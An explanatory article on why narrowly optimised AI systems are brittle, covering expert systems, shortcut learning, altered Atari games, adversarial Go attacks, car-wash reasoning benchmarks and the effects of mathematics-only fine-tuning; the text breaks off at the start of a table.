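# Why narrowly optimised AI systems are brittle, and how developers try to build balanced ones

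## What narrow optimisation and brittleness are

Narrow optimisation is training or tuning that rewards an AI system for its performance on one task or a small family of tasks. It often produces systems that do those tasks very well, but it is also a common source of brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. Engineers encountered brittleness in the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and it persists in the large language models behind today's assistants.

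In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network that underlies current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them, and the models were trained only to predict the next turn. They learned to find shortest paths very well. The researchers then tested them with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's proposed turn with another legal one, either chosen at random or the one the model had ranked lowest. They made sure that a route to the destination still existed after every detour. A driver who knows Manhattan copes with such detours easily, but the models became less able to reach the destination.

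Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implicit in the model's outputs and found it incoherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes such maps as containing streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, even when the model predicts the next turn almost perfectly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) objects that a map drawn from outputs cannot show whether the model has a bad map or has a good one but misjudges its own position and heading. In support, the paper reports that after an internal "compass" was disabled, the model still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. The two faults would presumably need different fixes. On either account, accuracy at predicting the next turn is a poor guide to whether the model can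 navigate.

In the detour experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained some models on near-shortest routes and others on random walks through the city. The random-walk models handled detours better, plausibly because random walks include situations that efficient routes don't.

That clue is easier to state with the idea of a training distribution, which is the range of examples in a system's training and how often each kind occurs. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the inputs a system receives in use differ from that distribution. The shift can be hard for a person to see. A detoured taxi is still on ordinary Manhattan streets, all of which may appear in the training data, and only the combination of junction, destination and unusual preceding turns is new.

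Narrowness is not a defect in itself. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that the success of expert programs at the time often came from their narrow focus. Problems start when a system is used in a wider range of situations than its training covered, as language models normally are.

### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. Since the text includes court rulings, recipes, computer code and family quarrels, the network has to learn a great deal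 of grammar and factual knowledge, and some reasoning, to predict it better. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow requests. It may respond to a question with four more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token, using the same kind of weight adjustment as in pretraining. The dataset is far smaller and more selective.

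In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns from its own attempts instead of from model answers, which researchers call on-policy learning. Each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. The score may come from another model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Suppose a mathematics problem has the answer 42 and the model writes eight solutions, three of which end in 42. Those three receive a reward of 1, the other five receive 0, and the update reinforces whatever led to the three correct answers. The check does not measure whether a reader could follow the working, or whether the model should have asked about an ambiguous phrase in the problem.

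The training distribution is about as broad as developers can make it in pretraining, but in later stages it can be broad or very narrow, depending on which examples and rewards the developer has. In discussions of any one stage, "base model" means the model as it was before that stage.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Further training changes the probabilities that a model gives to its next tokens, and researchers need a number for the size of the change. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

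$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, weighting each logarithm by P's probability for that outcome. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose a base model, Q, can only answer "yes" or "no" to a question and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. After tuning, the model, P, gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The "yes" term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.529, and the "no" term is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about −0.161. The divergence is their sum, 0.368. If tuning went further, to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence would be 0.637.

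The order of the two distributions matters. With the base model's probabilities as the weights, the same pairs give 0.511 and 1.614. This figure grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of "no" approaches zero, because the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities of "no" keeps growing while its weight stays at one half. In the original order, the figure can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, because the weight on "no" is the tuned model's probability, which shrinks towards zero.

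For a real language model, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and researchers add up or average the results over the positions in a text. During RL, many developers reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which keeps the tuned model near its base. KL divergence measures how much the outputs have changed on the texts examined, but not whether the change is an improvement or a loss.

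### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a developer trains a general assistant heavily on competition mathematics, using a verifiable reward, and users later complain. Their complaints could have quite different causes.

The assistant may solve competition problems in their usual form but get them wrong when someone rewords them or adds an irrelevant sentence. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because the trained skill itself fails under changed conditions. Testers can detect it by comparing the same model's scores on the original and altered problems. A common cause is shortcut learning, in which the model has learned to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere.

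Or the assistant may translate Portuguese badly now but have done it well before the mathematics training. This is called forgetting, and it means that training on something else has made the model lose a skill it had. The only way to establish it is to compare the base model with the tuned model on the same test, because a low score after training doesn't show that the score was higher before.

A different complaint might be that the assistant never asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. It did not ask before the training either, and the skill stayed weak because no reward depended on it. Comparing the model before and after training would not reveal the problem, because both versions have it. Developers can detect this kind of weakness only by comparing the model with an outside standard, such as what a competent colleague would do.

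Users will find these failures hard to tell apart. If a mathematics-tuned model gives a muddled explanation, it could have lost the skill or never developed it, and the remedy depends on which. Going back to the base model would restore the Portuguese but wouldn't help with the clarifying questions. Training on more varied mathematics problems might help with the rewording without improving the translation. Fixing one failure can also cause another, because adding a reward for a neglected skill means more training, which may damage other skills.

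The taxi model is a clear example of brittleness in the strict sense. It was trained from scratch, so it had no earlier skills to forget, and it doesn't need to be able to hold a conversation.

Two more terms describe a system's abilities as a whole. Jaggedness, which researchers have begun to measure, is the unevenness of those abilities across tasks, relative to what people find easy or hard. A model that proves theorems but miscounts the items in a short list is jagged, because a person who could prove the theorems could easily count the list. Balanced capability is competence without deep gaps across reasoning, communication and collaboration. It requires that no ability the others depend on in practice be missing. For example, a correct solution is useless if nobody can understand it. Scores need not be equal, since equal scores would mean little across tasks with different scales.

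### Expert systems and two early cures

The word "brittle" entered this discussion with expert systems, programs that contained the knowledge of a specialist field, usually as hand-written if–then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Physicians answered its questions about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and it then recommended antibiotics. When used as intended, it scored higher than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about the same as specialists in bacterial disease.

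McCarthy's account of MYCIN's mistakes includes an obvious failure and a hidden one. When given a bacterium outside its database, the program returned the message "unrecognized response". When the user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment, and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. MYCIN's rules covered organisms and drugs, but the program could not represent illness or death, so it could not detect that its advice was inadequate.

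In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) retell an example in which a user gives a skin-disease program the details of a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks about spots, the user reports reddish-brown ones, and the program diagnoses measles. Another program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old who claims to have held the same job for twenty years.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that the cure for brittleness was more knowledge. They said that people whose specialist knowledge runs out fall back on more general knowledge and on analogies with other fields, and that expert systems could do neither. In the CYC project, which began in 1984, staff would enter the missing knowledge by hand. This was knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. The team expected to enter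 at least a million facts. Lenat (1995) recalled starting with little hope of success but seeing no alternative. According to Panton and colleagues, the team considered having the program learn from text instead, but decided that this could not come first because books rarely state such facts as that the dead stay dead, and a program would need common sense to understand the books.

In his 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness", John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, proposed using general-purpose learning algorithms to make rule-based systems less brittle. In his "classifier systems", as Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe them, many if–then rules compete to act. Rules that lead to reward gain strength and pass part of the gain back to the earlier rules that led to them, and a genetic algorithm recombines successful rules into new ones. The system builds up broad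 default rules alongside more specific ones for particular cases, so an unfamiliar situation can still trigger a sensible response. Holland also wanted such a system to adapt without losing what it had already learned, and argued that new rules would not disrupt well-practised behaviour. Classifier systems were used in areas such as gas-pipeline control, though Forrest and Mitchell note that other forms of reinforcement learning are now more popular.

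### Why the problem outlived single-task systems

A present-day language model partly combines both cures. It learns its abilities, as Holland wanted, and has the broad background knowledge that Lenat wanted. The CYC team was too pessimistic about text, since pretraining on it conveys much of what they believed books leave out. Panton and colleagues list questions a reader must be able to answer to understand that Lincoln was assassinated, such as whether he was President two months later and whether a chair can be assassinated. Current assistants answer these easily. A taxi model or MYCIN fails outside its one task, whereas a general model has thousands of tasks, and its training covers many requests that would have been out of scope for the older systems.

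Brachman and Levesque (2022) argue in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that knowledge is not enough. They define brittleness as failure just outside a system's area of expertise, and hold that it affects systems trained on large amounts of data as much as it affected expert systems. In their view, these systems lack the ability to apply the right background knowledge at the right moment. Their examples, which include self-driving cars and early GPT models, are now old, and individual blunders of that kind tend to disappear with the next model. Their distinction between having a fact and applying it has held up better. The taxi dispute is about a similar distinction, between having a map and using it to navigate.

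Kriuk (2026) goes further in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* and claims that scale only produces "broader narrow intelligence". The monograph is self-published, and the chapter that makes this claim presents no experiment to support it. Kriuk also grants that large models cover a very wide range of tasks. But the claim fairly describes one risk. A wider training distribution still has limits, and users of a general model know less about where those limits lie than MYCIN's physicians did.

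Current training methods also bring back narrowness. After broad pretraining, developers train the models further on whatever they can score, and it is much easier to automatically score a mathematical answer or a piece of code than a tactful explanation or a well-timed question to a colleague. All this training adjusts the same weights. Adding a rule about meningitis to MYCIN left the text of every other rule unchanged, but an update that makes a neural network better at algebra changes weights that its Portuguese may also depend on.

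## Why a mastered skill fails when the task changes slightly

A training score measures how often a system gives the right answer. If several rules give the right answers on the training examples, they all earn the same score, so the score doesn't favour the one the developers intended. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

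A developer might train a program to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on whether the ground is green or yellow would both label every photograph correctly. Developers normally hold back some pictures for testing, but both rules will get those right too if they come from the same collection. The rules would give different answers for a cow on a beach, but the collection doesn't contain one. The developer could train the network twice from different random starting weights, get the same test score both times, and end up with two programs that label the cow on the beach differently.

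### Why training tends to settle on the easy cue

Neural networks often learn simple cues, such as colour, before complicated ones, such as the shape of an animal seen from any angle. Once a simple cue works on the training pictures, further training on them does little to replace it.

Suppose a network that chooses between two labels gives probability p to the correct label of a picture. Under the standard training method, training on that picture corrects the network's output score with a strength of 1 − p. At the start p is about 0.5, so the correction is about 0.5. If the network then learns the ground colour and p rises to 0.99, the correction falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. Shape is still a valid cue, but training on these pictures now barely pushes the network towards it.

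A few exceptions change this. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 pictures show an animal on the "wrong" ground. A network that relies on ground colour gives the correct label for each exception a probability of about 0.01, so each exception corrects the network with a strength of 0.99. Together the 20 exceptions contribute 19.8, about twice the 9.8 from the 980 ordinary pictures. The network can respond by learning shape, but it can also memorise the 20 exceptions and keep using the ground for everything else.

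Relying on the ground colour is an example of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of the known problems of neural networks are symptoms of it. They also point to related findings in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to learning systems in general, including biological ones.

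The video game Pong has a shortcut of this kind. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues, who found that trained agents relied on the opponent's position to return the ball. When researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour, the agents played worse, even though they could still see the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that was tracking the ball.

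### Game-playing agents on altered games

Researchers have long used games to study this problem because they can change one detail of a game and leave the rest alone. *Schema Networks* (2017) reports an early test with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The researchers trained agents on the standard layout with A3C, a leading RL method of the time, then tested them on altered layouts without further training. With the paddle a few pixels higher, agents that received only the screen image averaged 0.6 points per game. Agents that also received information about the objects on the screen averaged 11.1. The paper's own system, which learned rules of cause and effect and used them to plan its moves, averaged 41.4.

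The paper gives no A3C score for the standard layout, so it's hard to say how far the agents' scores fell. The agents also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what became usual for Atari games, so they may never have mastered Breakout.

The 2025 Atari study is much stronger on both points. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames and recorded their scores on both the original and altered games. An agent may fail at an altered game simply because the game is harder, so most of their changes made the games easier or left the difficulty alone. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, a change that people often don't notice.

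Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the altered versions. For 15 of the games, the researchers recruited about 130 people who were not expert players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People did better on 13 of the altered games and worse on two, most clearly Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

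The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The researchers picked these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, and the participants could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level over the full set of altered games, because it had started so far above it. Even so, anyone who can cross a busy road should be able to cross when the traffic stops, and such failures are difficult to explain unless the agents had learned something other than the intended skill.

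Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still did. One type of agent, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. An agent that receives objects instead of pixels cannot use visual shortcuts, but it can still rely on how those objects usually move, as the Pong agents did.

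### An opponent trained to find the weakness

The strongest Go programs seem less likely to fail this way because they learn by playing against themselves, so each version trains against an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether self-play had made KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, hard to exploit. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

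The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and repeated the attack.

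The new adversary exploited a different weakness. It steered the game towards positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo failed to protect the group before the adversary captured it. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo could examine 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched version when that version could examine ten million positions per move.

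The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. Other superhuman Go programs lose to the same strategy, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help. The programs probably share this flaw because self-play between competent players rarely produces these ring positions, so a program can handle them badly without lowering its training score.

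Unlike the weaknesses exposed by the Atari changes, this one was found through a deliberate search. Ordinary opponents would seldom encounter it, and KataGo's average play remains superhuman. The result matters most when a system faces people who gain from its failures.

### Language models trained on similar problems

A language model's later training can also be narrow. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how far the benefit of such training extends. They collected 44,785 problems from three mathematical benchmarks and one medical one, and used a text-embedding model to place problems with similar meanings close together. They used RL to train two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. Then they tested the models on five sets of 80 other problems at increasing distances from that centre.

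Each figure below is the trained model's accuracy minus that of the same model before this training, in percentage points.

| Distance from the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is the more convincing part of this result. The deficits in the last row are weak evidence because they amount to only three problems out of 80 (3.75 points) and two out of 80 (2.5 points). If a model solves about 60% of such problems, its score can easily change by five points with a different set of 80. Both versions of each model faced the same problems, which removes some of that noise but probably not enough to establish a loss. The farthest problems may also belong to another subject, in which case a real deficit there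 would partly reflect a loss of other skills. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on larger models.

Their other results show why an ordinary test set would miss the decline. After RL on the training problems of MATH, a standard benchmark, the 7B model solved 74.04% of the test problems. When the researchers trained it on the test problems themselves, it solved 74.00%. The test problems were so similar to the training problems that training on them directly did not raise this model's score.

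Chen and colleagues also rewrote MATH problems so that a stated false rule replaced a familiar one. In one example, the problem changed the order of arithmetic operations, but the model still calculated in the normal order. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on a standard set to 41.2% on the rewritten one, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The test covered only models already trained with RL, so it can't show whether the problem came from RL or pretraining.

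### The car wash

Much larger models also fail on small changes to familiar questions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a Mastodon user told four assistants he wanted to wash his car, and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Walking usually makes sense for short distances, and the assistants answered as if this were an ordinary question about distance.

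In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how distance and the need for the car together affect a model's choice between walking and driving. In seven open-weight models, they compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that properly took the need for the car into account would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

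None of the seven models showed that pattern. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. For example, at 10 metres Qwen3-32B had a log-odds score of +8.4 for walking to the coffee shop and +4.9 for walking to the car wash, which still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. It switched to driving to the car wash only at about two kilometres. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. The models could not write out any reasoning before answering in this test, which may have made them look worse than they would in normal use.

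The case of GPT-OSS-120B raises a problem for any test made up only of trick questions. A model that always recommends driving would get full marks without having considered the car at all. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", so an object too heavy to carry becomes one that a person can carry. They defined selectivity as

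$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where the first term is the probability that a model chooses the cautious option (driving, in the car-wash case) when the hidden requirement applies, and the second is the probability that it makes the same choice when the requirement is gone. A model that always chooses the cautious option scores zero.

The researchers tested ten models on these pairs in July 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of cases where it was needed and 31% where it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time it was needed, but also in 18% of the other cases. Human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, though this is inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the scenarios. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876.

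Results varied widely on scenarios like the car-wash question, where some object has to be at the destination. When that requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, GPT-5.4 47% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 28%. The original question had been circulating for months by then, so some models may have been trained on it.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark that includes slightly newer models, tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The tasks also contained numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising and declining the impossible task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models in fewer than 30%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept tasks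 on which a strong model had already failed. But they show that the weakness persisted in leading models of mid-2026, even though Claude Opus 4.7 scored about ten points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about four points higher than GPT-5.4. Neither study covers models released after July 2026.

Wu and colleagues also asked models about the relevant facts separately from the task, and the models could often state them. This fits Brachman and Levesque's distinction between having knowledge and applying it at the right moment. Sometimes a model even mentioned the obstacle and then carried on regardless, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the tasks.

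The failure looks like shortcut learning, in which the models rely on the distance because it is an easy cue. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study traced the failure to the models' training data or to a particular stage of training.

### What more varied training data fixes

If several rules fit the training data equally well, the obvious remedy is to add examples on which the wrong rules fail. The clearest test of this is in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on as many as they liked and test them on new ones. The table gives success rates in percent for a small network and a larger one.

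| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels of a game succeeded almost every time on those levels but failed on a third of new ones, probably because they had learned a good deal that was true only of those 100. Training on enough levels closed the gap, and a larger network needed far fewer of them. The number needed depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still scored about 12 points lower on new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000.

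Variety can also come from the agent's own behaviour. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones during training, the agent did better on new levels. This helped more than the other standard techniques they tried for reducing overfitting. The taxi models trained on random walks through Manhattan benefited similarly.

But the new CoinRun levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin was always at the far right. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right" therefore earned the same reward on every level, and no number of such levels could show the agent which goal was intended. Blüml and colleagues cite a 2022 study by di Langosco and colleagues as evidence that generated levels do not prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. Adding variety helps only if it breaks the link between the easy cue and the reward, and a developer has to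 suspect the cue before they can arrange that.

The Breakout researchers tried a version of this with coloured bricks. Six colours gave a point and two took one away. In training, the bricks appeared in random positions, so only colour predicted the reward. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The A3C agents showed no preference for either side, and their average score was close to zero. Randomising the positions had removed one misleading cue, but because good and bad bricks were mixed together in training, the agents probably had little reason to learn to aim.

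In Go, the equivalent remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add games against the adversary to the program's training. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. Go has so many possible positions that a program can learn to handle the particular attacks it trained against and still mishandle others based on the same idea. Blüml and colleagues did not train agents on the altered Atari games, but they warn that agents may eventually overfit to this set of alterations too.

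Training the mathematics models on more problems of the same kind barely improved their scores. The 7B model scored 73.6% on MATH's test set after RL on a tenth of the training problems and 74.0% after RL on all of them. The difficulty of the problems mattered more. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a single difficulty level, those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

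Researchers have mostly tried to improve answers to the car-wash question by changing the prompt, which is cheaper than retraining. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. With this prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question correctly in all 100 trials. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

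Prompts can also replace one error with another. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. On an earlier, looser set of 500 questions, the share it answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, the same instruction made it choose the cautious option unnecessarily more often, and its selectivity fell slightly. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in their main test produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Wu and colleagues report much better results from simple prompts on their own benchmark, but every task in it is impossible, so a prompt that made a model more likely to call any task impossible would also score well.

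## What training on one skill does to a model's other skills

Because a language model's skills share weights, training it on algebra can change its Portuguese. For example, a toy model might have two weights and compute a score by multiplying each weight by one feature of the input and adding the results. An algebra problem has the features (1, 0.5) and a Portuguese sentence has the features (0.2, 1). The algebra score is too low, so training raises the weights in proportion to the algebra features, by (0.4, 0.2). The algebra score rises by 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The Portuguese score also rises, by 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, although the update used only the algebra problem.

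The change improves the Portuguese score if that score was also too low, an effect researchers call transfer, but damages it if it was already right, which is how forgetting begins. If the two inputs had shared no features, the Portuguese score would not have changed. Developers control the size of these steps with a setting called the learning rate.

When an update during pretraining makes a model worse at Portuguese, later training tends to repair the damage, because the model soon sees more Portuguese text and its errors on that text correct the weights. When a developer trains only on mathematics, the model sees no Portuguese text that could correct the damage. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in small networks in 1989, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can calculate in advance which skills an update will help or harm in a network with billions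 of weights, so researchers train the model and then test it.

### Mathematics alone, by imitation and by reward

Most of this testing has involved mathematics, which developers like to train on because answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began by comparing more than 20 open-weight models that other developers had trained for reasoning, each with its own base model. They tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage.

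The detailed results cover 15 models. All nine that developers had trained with SFT had lower average scores on the non-reasoning tasks than their base models. Five of the six trained with RL had higher average scores than their base models, and the sixth had a slightly lower one.

The comparison between the SFT and RL models isn't decisive because the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as models that already followed instructions, while all six RL models began as pretrained models that had not been trained to do so. A model that already follows instructions has more to lose on these tests. A pretrained model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the form the test expects.

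Huan and colleagues avoid this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. For SFT, a larger model wrote out its reasoning and answer to each problem, and the smaller model learned to imitate the solutions with correct answers. For RL, the smaller model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward only for correct final answers. The table gives scores in percent.

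| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
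| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all 12 benchmarks. The SFT model learned almost as much contest mathematics but got worse on every non-reasoning test, losing 27 points on instruction following.

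Some of these losses probably don't reflect lost knowledge. HaluEval requires a "yes" or "no" answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model usually failed to give a usable answer. When asked to write a resignation email, an SFT model used many words, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", that the base model would have ranked lower. Imitating long mathematical solutions had apparently taught it to deliberate over everything, which may explain the low score. A model that doesn't answer in the requested form is still worse for users, but this may be easier to repair than a real loss of knowledge.

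### The Transferability Index and its weak point

To compare models that had learned different amounts of mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks g, they average the relative gains over the base model and divide the result by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{\text{tuned}_b - \text{base}_b}{\text{base}_b}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

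A positive index means that the other tasks improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means that they got worse.

The RL model's relative gains in mathematics were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. On the non-reasoning tasks, it gained 182% on CoQA, 9% on MC-TACO, 1% on IFEval and 14% on HaluEval, an average of 52%. The index is the non-reasoning average as a percentage of the mathematics average, or about +29.3 for this model. The SFT model lost an average of 65% on the non-reasoning tasks and gained an average of 157% in mathematics, which gives an index of −41.2. Both indices match the published figures.

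Almost all of the RL model's index comes from CoQA. The base model scored only 10 on it, so a gain of 18 points counts as 182%, while a gain of 6 points on MC-TACO counts as 9%. Without CoQA, the RL index falls from +29.3 to +4.6, while the SFT index changes only from −41.2 to −37.4. The damage from SFT therefore appears across the tests, but the claim that RL on mathematics improves non-reasoning skills rests mainly on one benchmark with a very low starting score.

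ACPBench distorts the index for other reasoning in the same way, because the base score was 10.7. Recalculated from the individual scores, that index is about +84 for RL and +86 for SFT, which would make SFT the marginally better method. Without ACPBench the figures are +15 and −0.5. (The paper prints +79.6 and +68.6, which its own scores don't reproduce. It also gives the RL model's average score on these four tests as 60.0, when the scores average 51.0.)

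A small gain in mathematics can also distort the index, so the individual scores are a better guide. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on solutions written without extended reasoning, and its non-reasoning index was −250. It lost an average of 45% on the non-reasoning tasks, compared with 65% for the other SFT model. Its index was six times worse only because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was just 18%.

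### The same lessons for a different model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same collection of mathematics problems and a similar RL recipe to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions. They tested both on mathematics and on 14 benchmarks in other areas. Each cell shows the score before and after RL.

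| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
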